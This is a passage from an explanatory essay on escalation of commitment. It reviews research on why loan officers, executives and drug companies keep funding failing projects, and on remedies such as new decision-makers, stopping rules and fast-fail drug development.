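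Tantri classed borrowers as weak if their earnings did not cover their interest payments before the crisis. In a given quarter, a bank had about a 3.8% chance of making a new loan to a weak borrower it already dealt with. Under a new chief, that chance fell by 2.4 percentage points relative to lending to other borrowers. The fall for weak borrowers alone was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. A later audit found larger hidden losses at banks that had kept their chief through the crisis, which suggests that the old chiefs were not lending because they knew these borrowers were sounder than they looked. In normal times, old and new chiefs treated weak borrowers alike. New chiefs also put off admitting losses at banks short of capital, where admitting them could have made the bank fail and ended their own careers.

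Chulkov and Barron studied companies in general, examining 3,596 departures of chief executives from 3,061 American firms between 1993 and 2017. They compared each firm's return on assets in the chief executive's last year with its industry's. Firms publish their accounts for that year only after it ends.

| Reason for departure | Departures | Change in relative return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| Illness or death | 127 | −0.3 points (not significant) |
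| Planned succession | 2,015 | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Unplanned: resigned, retired before 60 or fired | 1,454 | −4.3 points |

Reports of newly discontinued operations, parts of the business that a firm is closing or selling, also rose significantly only with unplanned departures. Chulkov and Barron conclude that some chief executives prolong failing investments and leave before the failures show up in the accounts, while others are found out and fired.

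A more ordinary explanation is that a bad year can push a chief executive out before the annual accounts appear, because American firms publish quarterly results and directors see more than the public does. The study also cannot show that the former chief executive had kept any particular business going against the evidence. Its results are consistent with the reputation model but support it less strongly than the Indian retirements do.

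An organisation can also keep the same decision-maker and monitor them more closely. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined the intended and unintended consequences of one organisation's attempt to curb irrational commitment. A foreseeable side effect is delayed risk ratings. If a poor rating leads to closer scrutiny of a loan or its transfer to a colleague, an officer who wants to keep control of the loan has a reason to delay the rating. The extra monitoring would then start late for the loans that need it most.

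### Telling reputation from self-justification

Replacing the decision-maker cannot by itself separate the two explanations, because a new person has neither a past choice to justify nor a reputation tied to it. *Inheriting Losers* (Jin and Scherbina, 2011) has this limitation. New mutual fund managers sold the poorly performing stocks they had inherited at a higher rate than their other stocks, and these sales improved the funds' results. Jin and Scherbina accept that the previous managers may have kept the stocks because they could not ignore sunk costs or because they were protecting their careers. The preference experiments of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the previous managers thought more highly of those stocks.

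A better test would vary the risk of exposure while keeping the person and the past choice the same. People who are hiding bad news about a client should admit it shortly before a successor would find it, whereas people who are deceiving themselves should continue to do so regardless of the date.

Hertzberg and colleagues studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 corporate borrowers in the Argentine business of a multinational bank. The bank recommended that no officer handle the same borrower for more than three years. Each month, the officers rated how likely their borrowers were to repay. During the first two years, their ratings grew steadily more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same firms. By the end of the second year, firms with the best rating were defaulting as often as those one grade below, once other banks' ratings were taken into account. In the third year, with a handover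 approaching, the officers downgraded their weaker borrowers, and by the end of that year the gap in default rates between the two grades was 28 percentage points.

The same change appeared when the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it. Computer-generated ratings based on financial data showed no such pattern. Officers also had good reason to fear reporting bad news, because those who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. The damage was two to four times greater if a successor exposed the problem. Downgrades in an officer's first six months with a borrower carried no penalty. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably secure, did not change their ratings as the handover approached.

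Self-justification does not easily explain this timing or the difference between older and younger officers. The study is the best evidence here that concern for reputation delays bad news, though it comes from a single bank. It measured what officers reported, not whether they kept funding bad borrowers, although the bank's lending followed the ratings more closely as the ratings became more accurate. Bad outcomes can hurt careers elsewhere too. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) tracked nearly 1,500 Wall Street bankers and found that they were more likely to leave their bank after a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or was downgraded.

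Chulkov and Barron's results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. If self-justification were the main cause, successors should also be free to close failing businesses after a planned retirement, but discontinued operations did not rise significantly then. This might instead be because planned successors tend to continue their predecessors' policies, and because some former chief executives stay on as senior board members, where they could defend their old decisions.

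Reputation cannot be the whole explanation for escalation. In the experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, people kept a worse lottery even though they had no career at stake. In the takeovers Guenzel studied, the cost changes came from public stock prices, so the chief executive had nothing to hide, although selling at a larger recorded loss might still have been embarrassing. The two motives probably operate together in many organisations, and the evidence does not show which is more important overall.

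### When a newcomer condemns a good project

A successor has no reason to protect a predecessor's bad project but may have a reason to end a good one. The project in the first worked example has a 50% chance of success and an expected gain of 2 million from continuing. If it succeeds, the predecessor will get most of the credit and the successor will gain only, say, 20,000. If it fails, the successor will lose 50,000 for having been in charge. Continuing is worth 0.5 × 20,000 − 0.5 × 50,000 = −15,000 to the successor, who therefore stops the project. Nobody will learn that this was a false stop, and an early write-off also lowers the baseline from which the successor can show improvement.

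Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, found signs of such excess caution in 79 CEO changes at India's government-owned banks. New CEOs raised provisions relative to income by 8.5% in their first quarter, and lending fell by about 7% during the year of the change. Most of the extra provisions anticipated later bad loans, so they were not just an accounting trick. But the fall in lending did not come from cutting off borrowers the bank had been keeping afloat, and share prices fell by 1.7% around the new CEO's first results. Sarkar and colleagues think the new CEOs were protecting themselves from losses they might have inherited. Tantri's later study suggests that a newcomer's caution is more useful in a crisis, when a bank has more bad loans to stop.

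The new loan officers in Argentina do not seem to have invented bad news to look perceptive, since their ratings predicted default as accurately as those of the officers they replaced. They also had less opportunity to do so than someone judging a research project, because a firm that keeps paying its debts soon shows that a bad rating was wrong, while a project whose funding has ended can't be checked in this way.

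Changing the decision-maker can also make people work less hard. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that rotation disciplines people when a manager can verify the relevant information. When the information consists of impressions that nobody else can check, the manager cannot tell whether the old or the new person is to blame for a failure, so both can slacken. A newcomer also lacks what the previous person knew about the project. Chulkov and Barron cite a 2021 experimental study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt that questions whether handing the decision to someone else is an effective remedy.

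The case for someone new is therefore strongest when the current manager is withholding bad news that records can confirm, and weakest when the decision rests on personal judgement and nobody would ever discover that a project had been stopped by mistake. Some funders change decision-makers routinely, as the American energy-research agency ARPA-E does with its programme directors. A backer could instead give the decision to a reviewer who did not choose the project, will not inherit it and has no rival project to fund, and ask for written evidence before any project is stopped. Scheduling that review well in advance might reveal much of the bad news before the reviewer arrives, since the Argentine officers became more candid even about borrowers they went on to keep.

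## When companies stop new products and drugs

Companies usually develop products in stages. After each stage, managers review the project and either fund the next stage or end the project. *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) compared several surveys, which found that about 40% of launched products still fail. A failed launch may have been a reasonable bet, so the failure rate alone can't show that managers continue too often. Researchers have therefore tested managers with invented products whose prospects the researchers control, and have studied drug trials, where companies' real decisions leave a public record.

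### Managers with a failing product

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives whether to continue with a product whose launch had gone badly. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of them chose to continue, depending on the version of the experiment. Twenty academic experts who were given the financial information for the same decision all chose to stop.

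Boulding, Morgan and Staelin then tested five ways of helping executives to stop. Better information made little difference. Having executives write their own stopping rule at launch also helped little, and some ignored the rule they had written. The best remedies were a stopping rule fixed in advance by someone else and a new decision-maker when the decision to stop came up. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (2017), Boulding, Guha and Staelin later questioned whether a new decision-maker is needed when a project's backer has the option to change course.

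Schmidt recruited 285 people from executive MBA programmes, with an average of seven years' work experience, to manage the development of a car sensor through several reviews. Half of them chose which of two sensors to develop, and the rest took over a project that a predecessor had started. Some managed a radically new sensor, such as a corrosion-resistant airbag sensor made with diamond, while others managed one that was slightly smaller or cheaper than existing sensors. Top management required a 30% market share and a profit, and all participants saw the same figures.

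| Review | Market share | Annual profit | Already spent | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (forecast) | 28% | $2.2 million | $0.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Second (forecast) | 24% | $0.7 million | $3.7 million | $12.0 million |
| Third (after launch) | 19% | −$1.5 million | $15.7 million | $0.25 million |

At the first review, 84% of the people who had chosen their product continued, compared with 69% of those who had inherited it. People were also more likely to continue with a radically new sensor (82%) than with a minor improvement (72%). The two effects were not additive, since only 60% of people who had inherited a minor improvement continued, compared with 79% to 85% in each of the other three groups.

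About 36% of participants continued at the second review. Responsibility no longer had a statistically significant effect on this decision, but 43% of people with a radically new sensor continued, compared with 30% of the others. By the third review, neither responsibility nor novelty had a detectable effect. Both effects were small even at their strongest. Responsibility explained about 4% of the variation in people's willingness to pay at the first review, and novelty explained about 2% at the second.

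Schmidt treated stopping as the right decision throughout because the forecasts fell short of management's targets, but a product can miss its targets and still pass the continuation rule. At the first review, spending another $15.2 million on a product expected to earn $2.2 million a year could be defended, since it would recover the money in about seven years. At the second review, the product would have needed $12 million more and earned only $0.7 million a year, so recovering the money would have taken 17 years. Most participants responded to the worsening forecasts, but the third who still paid at the second review are better evidence of escalation than those who paid at the first.

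The effect of novelty is harder to judge. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone suggest that managers are reluctant to end a really new product because it excites them, and they returned to the subject in a 2002 article. But managers might also reasonably put less trust in a sales forecast for a product unlike anything on the market. Schmidt's results count against this defence. His participants were just as committed when he told them the forecast came from prestigious research firms with an accurate record as when he told them it came from sales staff who had been unreliable.

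### Optimism that outlasts the evidence

A manager may keep a failing product because she launched it, or because she read the original forecast and still believes it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two causes. Their 142 participants, about two-thirds MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch a new valve for lorries.

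People in one group decided whether to launch the valve. They learned that a success would probably put them on a fast track to senior management, and anyone who chose to launch became the product's brand manager. People in the other group gave their opinions anonymously to a boss who made the decision, then spent two years on another project before returning to help review the valve. Both groups read a promising forecast and recorded what they expected.

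Two years after launch, a production problem that nobody could fix had held down the valve's market share. An analyst's new forecast valued the product at much less than the company was certain to get by withdrawing it and selling the equipment. The forecast addressed a complaint that participants in many earlier experiments did not know what further spending would earn. Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or whose own forecasts implied that they would have opposed it. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) kept the product.

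Participants' first impressions distorted how they handled the bad news. People who had begun with a higher opinion of the whole project rated the same disappointing market share more favourably. Participants also tended to give market share less weight if they thought it had worsened, even though the analyst had told them it accounted for 70% of the product's prospects. For each point a factor's rating fell on a nine-point scale, they lowered its importance by about two points out of 100.

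Participants also counted their early optimism twice. They could have updated their overall opinion either by adjusting the old one for the news or by forming a new one from their revised estimates of market share, growth and competition. Either method alone takes the earlier evidence into account. Participants mixed the two, so their early optimism influenced the new opinion through both the revised estimates and the old opinion.

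Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that these beliefs, rather than involvement in the launch, drive escalation. The evidence that beliefs matter is good, but the evidence that involvement doesn't is weaker. Before the researchers accounted for beliefs, people who had made the launch decision had about 2.3 times the odds of continuing compared with those who had not. Accounting for beliefs lowered this only slightly, to about 2.2, though it was no longer statistically significant. Only 39 of the people analysed were in the less involved group, so involvement may have an effect of its own that this experiment was too small to confirm.

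The result shows why a new decision-maker may not be enough. A colleague who read and liked the original business case can make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project and using stopping rules based on objective data. They also suggest asking managers to write down how they might be wrong. A newcomer may also lack useful knowledge, so giving them the decision works best when a current forecast already includes what the company has learned, as in the valve case.

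Managers' past mistakes also affect whether they continue later projects. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers for *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*. Wrongly continuing an earlier project made managers expect to regret doing so again, which reduced escalation among those who worried less about duties and losses. When managers had instead stopped a promising project too soon, they came to expect regret from stopping, and this increased escalation among those most focused on gains. A company often discovers that it stopped too soon only when a competitor succeeds with something similar. A single conspicuous success elsewhere could therefore lead some managers to continue a weak project of their own, even if that success is not evidence about their project.

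The way managers are paid can also lead a company to continue with a bad product. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, argue that a bonus for success encourages managers to work hard, but also to press on when they learn that demand will be low. The company can pay them to stop, but this reduces their incentive to work for success. Suppose a manager earns $100,000 for a success and nothing for stopping. If the company offers $40,000 for stopping, the manager earns only $60,000 more by succeeding, and the company must raise the success bonus to $140,000 to restore the original difference. Tolerating some bad products may be cheaper.

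### What happened to 235 cancer drugs

Drug trials show what companies do when they are spending their own money. A new drug must go through three phases of human trials before an American company can apply to sell it. Phase I safety trials usually have fewer than 30 participants, Phase II trials of safety and effectiveness have up to a few hundred, and Phase III trials can have thousands. In a sample of drugs from large companies that Guedj and Scharfstein cite, the three phases cost an average of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million respectively. Stopping after Phase I therefore avoids most of the expense.

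Guedj and Scharfstein used reports published between 1990 and 2002 to identify 235 cancer drugs that public companies had put into Phase I trials. Cancer suited the study because researchers can compare results across drugs using a standard measure of success, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. They classed a company as "early-stage" if its annual revenue was below $30 million. The median early-stage company had revenue of $7 million, compared with $13 billion for the "mature" companies, which had medicines on sale or about to go on sale.

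Early-stage firms took 61.4% of their candidates into Phase II within two years, while mature firms took 45.3%. Better drugs probably don't explain the difference, because the early-stage firms had worse results in Phase II. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% for the mature firms, and 13.6% of their Phase II candidates entered Phase III within three years, compared with 34.9%.

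| Company | Candidates in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of these, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early-stage, all | 96 | 59 (61%) | 8 (14%) |
| Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

Within these time limits, mature firms took about three drugs into Phase II for each one that reached Phase III, and early-stage firms took more than seven. At $24 million a trial, mature firms would have spent roughly $70 million on Phase II for each drug that reached Phase III, and early-stage firms roughly $175 million, although small companies may run cheaper trials.

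The gap in response rates is less certain than it appears from the averages. Among the 108 trials that began within two years of Phase I, the simple difference was 4.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. It grew to 5.9 points and became significant once Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for the type and stage of cancer and patients' earlier treatment. These adjustments are sensible because some cancers respond to treatment much more readily than others.

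### One project or many

Guedj and Scharfstein attribute the difference to what managers lose when a drug fails. An early-stage firm that drops its only candidate must close or start again with another. Either way, its managers lose the private benefit they get from the project's survival, so they have a reason to continue even when stopping would be better for shareholders.

A research director at a mature firm also benefits from running trials, but has several drugs to choose from. Suppose the director has five candidates and money for two Phase II trials. If every trial brings the director the same private benefit, the director may as well choose the two candidates with the highest expected value. The economist Jeremy Stein made this argument in 1997 about companies that divide money among competing projects. The argument holds only if the person choosing has no favourite. A scientist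 who has spent ten years on one of the five drugs may be as attached to it as the founder of a small firm, so someone more senior needs to make the choice.

An early-stage firm's cash determines whether its managers can act on their attachment. A firm that needs outside money for a trial has to persuade investors that they will get it back. In the symbols of the continuation rule, if the firm already has cash *C*, it must raise *I* − *C*, and investors will supply this only if

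*p* × *X* > *I* − *C*

In the earlier example, a project costs another 4 million and has a 25% chance of paying 12 million. Its expected payoff is 3 million, so continuing loses 1 million on average. A firm with only half a million in cash would need 3.5 million from investors, who would refuse because that is more than the expected payoff. A firm with 2 million would need only another 2 million, and investors could agree because they would have a claim on a payoff worth 3 million on average. The loss would fall on the existing shareholders, whose 2 million had covered the gap between the project's cost and its expected payoff.

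The results broadly fit this account. Early-stage firms with more than $30 million in cash took 76% of their candidates into Phase II, while those with less took 51%, close to the mature firms' 45%. Tumours shrank in only about 4% of the cash-rich firms' Phase II patients. Only one of these firms' 31 Phase II candidates entered Phase III within three years.

That last figure exaggerates the effect of cash. When Guedj and Scharfstein used a method that allows for drugs still waiting to advance and does not impose a three-year limit, cash-rich firms moved drugs into Phase III at 35% of the mature firms' rate and cash-poor firms at 45%, so the contrast between the two groups of small firms mostly disappeared. The same method still showed a clear difference between them at the earlier step. Cash-rich firms moved drugs into Phase II at 2.2 times the mature firms' rate, while cash-poor firms did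 so at 1.2 times that rate, which was not significantly different from the mature firms' rate.

The three-year limit also leaves out how the drugs fared later. Guedj and Scharfstein recorded the status of every candidate at the end of their study.

| Status of candidate | Mature firms | Early-stage firms |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinued, or no development reported | 43% | 25% |
| Still in Phase I | 11% | 10% |
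| Still in Phase II | 19% | 42% |
| In Phase III or preparing to seek approval | 12% | 17% |
| On sale | 15% | 6% |

By then, 23% of the early-stage firms' candidates were in Phase III or beyond, close to the mature firms' 27%, so much of the earlier gap was due to speed. However, early-stage firms had ended far fewer of their projects, and their share still in Phase II was more than twice that of mature firms. Managers' reluctance to stop projects would explain this pattern, although some of those drugs may have been making slow but real progress. The extra Phase II trials had not yet produced a higher share of medicines on sale.

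### Other explanations for the small firms' record

Small firms may run trials badly because they lack practice. Economists Patricia Danzon, Sean Nicholson and Nuno Sousa Pereira found in 2003 that small firms were slightly more likely than large ones to enter Phase II but less likely to go on to Phase III. They took this as evidence that companies learn by doing. Guedj and Scharfstein think reluctance to stop could produce the same pattern. Their comparison of small firms with more and less cash supports this view, since inexperience does not explain why the firms with more cash got worse results. But this evidence is not decisive, because the two groups advanced to Phase III at similar rates when the three-year limit was removed.

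The 16-point gap in entry to Phase II hardly changed when Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for tumour response and side effects in Phase I, the size of the market and how many similar drugs had come before. The small firms may still have started with different drugs, because these measures are crude. Phase I results did little to predict which drugs would advance, even in cancer, where Phase I participants have the disease, and a company knows things about its drug that it does not publish.

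Firms also do not acquire cash at random. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that companies raise more of it when investors value the industry highly, and such periods might attract weaker projects. A firm might raise money because it has already decided to run a Phase II trial. Either possibility could make a cash-rich firm look careless even if the cash had not changed any decision.

Small firms might also be rational to test drugs with a lower chance of success if those drugs would earn more when they worked. But the seven approved drugs from early-stage firms sold less than those from mature firms. Their first-year sales averaged $13 million, compared with $100 million for the 17 mature firms' drugs with available figures, and their third-year sales were about half as large as those of the mature firms' drugs. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because there were few drugs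 and a large company's sales force can sell more of the same medicine.

Managers of a nearly bankrupt company may also gamble on any trial that could rescue it, since shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. If so, the firms with the least cash should have been the most likely to continue, but they were not. They may have wanted to gamble but lacked the money, so this finding does not show that they judged their drugs more soberly.

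A better rational defence is that firms differ in their alternative to continuing, *A* in the continuation rule. A mature firm that drops a weak drug can move its staff and laboratories to a stronger one. An early-stage firm has no other drug waiting, and its specialised team may be worth little if it closes. It should therefore sometimes continue at odds that a mature firm would rightly reject, even if its managers have no private benefit at stake. This defence is less convincing when a firm has unspent cash, which it can return to shareholders at full value. Still, part of the difference between small and large firms is probably sensible.

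The mature firms' decisions are also an imperfect standard, because these firms drop some drugs for reasons unrelated to the science. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites an analysis of 30 companies in which about 20% of terminations had non-scientific causes, such as a tight budget or a change of strategy. Some of these drugs might have worked. The simulations by Burt and colleagues also suggest that advancing many useless treatments can be profitable if it avoids losing a few good ones. The cancer data best support the conclusion that early-stage firms with plenty of cash continue too readily, but how much too readily is unclear without knowing how the abandoned drugs would have performed.

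Such firms may still be worth founding. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that a scientist who sells a discovery to a large company gives up control over later discoveries that grow out of it, and a contract written in advance can seldom guarantee full payment for them. Scientists who run their own firms have more to gain from making those discoveries, but they also have a stronger reason to keep testing a drug that should be dropped.

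### Licensed drugs and bonuses for progress

Early-stage firms' candidates entered Phase II about as often with an alliance as without one, although a partner with its own money at stake might be expected to stop weak projects. Of these candidates, 62.5% already had an alliance, usually one in which a large pharmaceutical company helped pay for trials in return for the right to sell the drug. In a separate 2004 paper, Guedj found that large companies were more likely to move a drug into Phase II when developing it with an early-stage firm than when working alone.

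Licensing can work differently, because the large company buys the rights to a drug and takes control of its development. Da Rin and colleagues compared drugs that established companies had licensed with drugs they had developed themselves. The licensed drugs were more likely to succeed in trials, even after adjusting for the phase, the disease and other features of the project. Many licensed drugs begin at small firms, which have a poor record, but buyers license only some of the drugs on offer. They also usually owe further payments as a drug advances, which gives them a reason to examine it closely before buying.

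Careful selection explains some of the difference. At the time of the deal, industry analysts rated the licensed drugs more likely to win approval and expected them to sell better. Contracts also make it harder for a buyer to drop a licensed drug for business reasons, which would raise its measured success rate. Da Rin and colleagues therefore excluded projects that ended for non-technical reasons, and they still found a difference.

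They trace part of it to how managers are paid. In 2000, 14% of the companies in their sample rewarded managers for meeting research goals, often based on how many drugs moved to the next phase. By 2020, 69% did. Companies with these schemes took more internal drugs into clinical trials, and less promising ones. Most of the gap in success between licensed and internal drugs came from these companies. Guedj and Scharfstein had accepted that managers at large firms may benefit from moving drugs along, but expected them to choose the best candidates. A bonus for the number of drugs that advance gives managers a reason to be less selective, because they gain more if a weak drug advances than if it is stopped.

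The pay schemes hurt internal drugs relative to licensed ones only in Phase II. In Phases I and III, they made no difference or helped. Da Rin and colleagues attribute this to how much managers can hide in Phase II. Research teams know more than their superiors about whether a drug is ready for that phase, and one more failure is unlikely to embarrass anyone because only 29% of drugs succeed there, compared with 52% in Phase I and 58% in Phase III. According to an industry analysis they quote, when a weak project finally ends, "team members may be praised for their perseverance."

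Companies choose their own pay schemes, so those with weak research may have adopted progress bonuses in the hope of improving it. But weak research alone should also have hurt internal drugs in the other phases. The harm was concentrated in Phase II, which makes it more likely that the bonuses led managers to advance drugs they had reason to doubt.

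## Rewarding people for stopping early in drug development

A drug can take about eight years to get from its first human trial to an application for approval. Few companies will wait that long to reward the people developing it, many of whom will have changed jobs by then, so companies reward progress along the way. According to *Unlocking Productivity in Biopharmaceutical R&D*, a report by Tollman, Panier and colleagues for the consultancy BCG, this can lead a team to run trials in a disease for which the company will never seek approval, or to leave out a slow but informative part of a trial, in order to reach the next milestone on time. People also gain reputation, resources and better chances of promotion when their drug advances, and may lose them if it is dropped.

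Tollman and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "progression-seeking", or moving a drug forward even when the evidence may not justify it. The drug's supporters play down its weaknesses, win over committee members before the meeting and blame poor results on a lack of funding. "Truth-seeking" means trying to find out whether the drug works and accepting either answer. *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues, 2020) uses the related term "progression bias" for a reluctance to end failing projects quickly.

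Research as well as consultants' experience supports this diagnosis. Da Rin and colleagues linked bonuses for progress to weaker drugs in Phase II. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) found that when a trial finished late for reasons apparently unrelated to the drug's quality, the company became much less likely to end the project afterwards. The effect was stronger where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price, and where the chief executive had personally started the project. Changing how project teams are paid would not remove either influence.

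### Making failure cheap

A company has limited money and staff, so working on a weak drug can delay a better one. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) put the cost of a drug in clinical trials at about $30,000 a day, or $11 million a year. It also quoted Gary Cupit, a Novartis vice-president, as saying "we always cling to products a year longer than we should."

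Steven Paul, who had run research at the drug company Eli Lilly, and his colleagues proposed a "quick win, fast fail" approach in 2010. A company first runs small, cheap tests for proof of concept, which is evidence that a drug does something useful in people. It pays for the expensive work only if the drug passes, and spends the savings on testing more candidates. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016) give the figures behind this proposal in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. Only 4.1% of research projects ended in an approved drug, and each approval cost $873 million, including the cost of failures but not the cost of capital. Clinical trials accounted for $548 million of that.

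Suppose, with invented figures, that a small human test costs $5 million, and that the manufacturing, formulation and long safety studies needed for larger trials cost another $10 million. One drug in five passes the test. A company that does all this work at once spends $15 million on each drug, or $75 million for each one that passes. A company that waits for the test result before doing the rest spends $5 million on each of five drugs and $10 million on the one that passes, a total of $35 million.

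Waiting delays the drugs that pass. Let *q* be the chance of passing, *L* the cost of the later work and *D* what the delay costs the company when a drug passes. Waiting pays if

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *q* × *D*

Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $40 million for a drug with a 20% chance of passing, or less than $2.5 million for one with an 80% chance. Fast failure is therefore better suited to drugs that are unlikely to succeed than to drugs a company already has good reason to trust.

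*Torching the Haystack* (2013), by Dennis and Clare Lendrem, presents a model in which dropping weak drugs quickly shortens the expected time to market, cuts costs and raises productivity. McMeekin and colleagues contrast this with the industry's efforts in the 1990s to speed up the few drugs that succeed. Development times halved, but research productivity fell.

### Lilly's Chorus unit

Lilly tried this approach before Paul and his colleagues published their proposal. In 2002 it set up Chorus, a small unit that worked apart from its main laboratories and took drugs only as far as proof of concept. When Longman described the unit in *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, in about 2007, its 24 employees were managing eight drugs and outsourcing most of the work. They assumed that a drug arriving at Chorus had a 10% chance of reaching the market, and they put off anything that would not help show whether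 it worked. The staff had not discovered these drugs and would not launch them, so they probably had less to lose when one failed.

Chorus, a unit designed to stop drugs quickly, began with four drugs that Lilly had shelved. Three failed. The fourth, a painkiller, became Chorus's first success. Lilly had stopped it too soon, because a chemically related molecule was toxic, but the painkiller turned out not to share the problem. Chorus gave 35 healthy volunteers a liquid version every half hour for six hours instead of developing a slow-release pill. The drug relieved pain about as well as gabapentin, an existing medicine. The work took 29 months, compared with Lilly's average of 40, and cost $3.2 million.

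The trade publication Pharmafile later quoted Lilly as saying that Chorus reached decisions about 12 months earlier than the industry's usual approach and at about half the cost, and that six of its first 17 drugs had achieved proof of concept. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015), Lilly's own account of the unit's first ten years, reported large savings in time and money. Schuhmacher and colleagues estimated that Chorus was 3 to 10 times as productive as Lilly's usual model, mainly because its drugs were more likely to succeed in Phase II.

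These comparisons are hard to interpret. Lilly's main laboratories did manufacturing and formulation work alongside the early trials, whereas a successful Chorus drug needed another 6 to 12 months of preparation before larger trials could begin. Adding that to the painkiller's 29 months gives a total of 35 to 41, so Chorus may have saved little time on it. The clearest saving was on drugs that failed. On the other hand, *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* describes Chorus as better suited to drugs with less proven biological targets and higher technical risks, which would make its results more impressive.

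Chorus also had trouble persuading the rest of Lilly. When Longman wrote, Lilly's main research organisation had accepted only two of Chorus's drugs for full development. Roche had tried a similar model in the late 1990s and abandoned it. Chorus did not transform Lilly's overall results, though these are not a fair test of it, because it handled few drugs and started them too recently for most to have reached the market. Schuhmacher and colleagues calculate that between 2006 and 2014 Lilly spent $40 billion on research and won approval for four new drugs, the second-highest cost per drug among 13 large companies.

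### AstraZeneca's five questions

AstraZeneca changed its whole research organisation. Its success rate had been below the industry average, and in 2011 it began to judge projects on five points:

- **Target:** does the molecule or process that the drug acts on really drive the disease?
- **Tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the right part of the body?
- **Safety:** is there an adequate margin between a useful dose and a harmful one?
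- **Patients:** can the company identify the people most likely to benefit?
- **Commercial potential:** would the drug be valuable enough to doctors and those who pay for it?

The company also encouraged truth-seeking and made its decisions more quantitative. Its research head, Mene Pangalos, estimated that he had closed about half the projects he found when he arrived, according to Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge*.

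By the company's own calculation, the chance that a drug chosen for development would complete Phase III successfully rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. In 2018, Pangalos said the improvement would be "a blip" unless it lasted another five or ten years.

It is unclear how much truth-seeking contributed to the rise, because AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets, designed drugs, tested their safety and selected patients. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate even if nobody had become more willing to stop a project. The rate was also unusually low to begin with, so it would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

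A company's success rate can also rise without it launching any more medicines. Suppose a company puts 100 drugs into development and four succeed. If it had dropped 79 of the failures beforehand, four of the remaining 21 would have succeeded, which is 19%. It would have saved a lot of money but launched the same four drugs. If it had been harsher and kept only 16 drugs, three of which succeeded, its success rate would also have been 19%, despite losing a working medicine. To judge a policy of stopping early, a company needs to know how many drugs succeeded and how much it spent on development, as well as the percentage that succeeded.

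### Whether companies now stop sooner

*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) traced 50,150 projects, the largest dataset on the question. About 70% of the projects that began between 2000 and 2009 ended in the same year they entered preclinical research, the laboratory and animal work that precedes human trials. This was an increase of roughly 20% over the previous decade. Failure rates in human trials were lower for phases that began in 2010–2013 than for those that began in 2000–2009, although the fall in Phase III was not statistically significant.

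The best-known reforms probably did not cause the faster stopping, because the comparison covers projects that began before 2010 and AstraZeneca introduced its framework in 2011. Chorus already existed but was far too small to affect an industry-wide figure. Stopping sooner also did not immediately improve the drugs that remained. Failure rates in human trials were higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and they stayed above the 1990s level after 2010. If companies had simply become better at removing bad drugs early, more of the remaining drugs should have succeeded. However, companies may have been attempting to treat harder diseases, which would hide such an improvement.

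Pammolli and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the later fall in failure rates, including genetic evidence about targets, better selection of patients and the growing use of antibodies as drugs. They also count a drug's use against each disease as a separate project, so a company can end a project while still developing the same drug for another disease.

Projects also end for reasons unrelated to whether the drug works. The software company Epistemic AI (2026) publicised an analysis in which strategic business decisions were the most common reason Phase II and III trials were terminated between 2013 and 2023. The data show that companies ended more projects early, but are not enough to establish whether those were the right projects to end.

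### Working drugs lost along the way

The case against stopping sooner is that companies already discard many drugs that work. In the simulation by Burt and colleagues, current practice loses 14.9 of every 25 working drugs, including those that fail in Phase III. Larger Phase II trials reduce the loss to 8.8 but raise the total cost of trials from $6.7 billion to $12.0 billion. The increase is about $0.9 billion for each additional success, well below the $2.5 billion Burt and colleagues assume each success returns.

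Small early trials often measure an immediate biological response, which is easier to detect than a lasting benefit to patients. Burt and colleagues allowed for this by assuming larger effects in Phase II, and bigger trials still did better. However, bigger trials lose much of their advantage when few candidates work, so small trials are easiest to defend for candidates that are unlikely to work, like those Chorus took on.

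A company can't judge an early test only by the drugs that pass it. Chorus designed its tests to raise a drug's estimated chance of reaching the market from 10% to at least 25%. Two quite different tests could do that for 100 drugs, of which 10 would succeed if developed fully:

| | Good drugs passed | Bad drugs passed | Chance of success after passing | Good drugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
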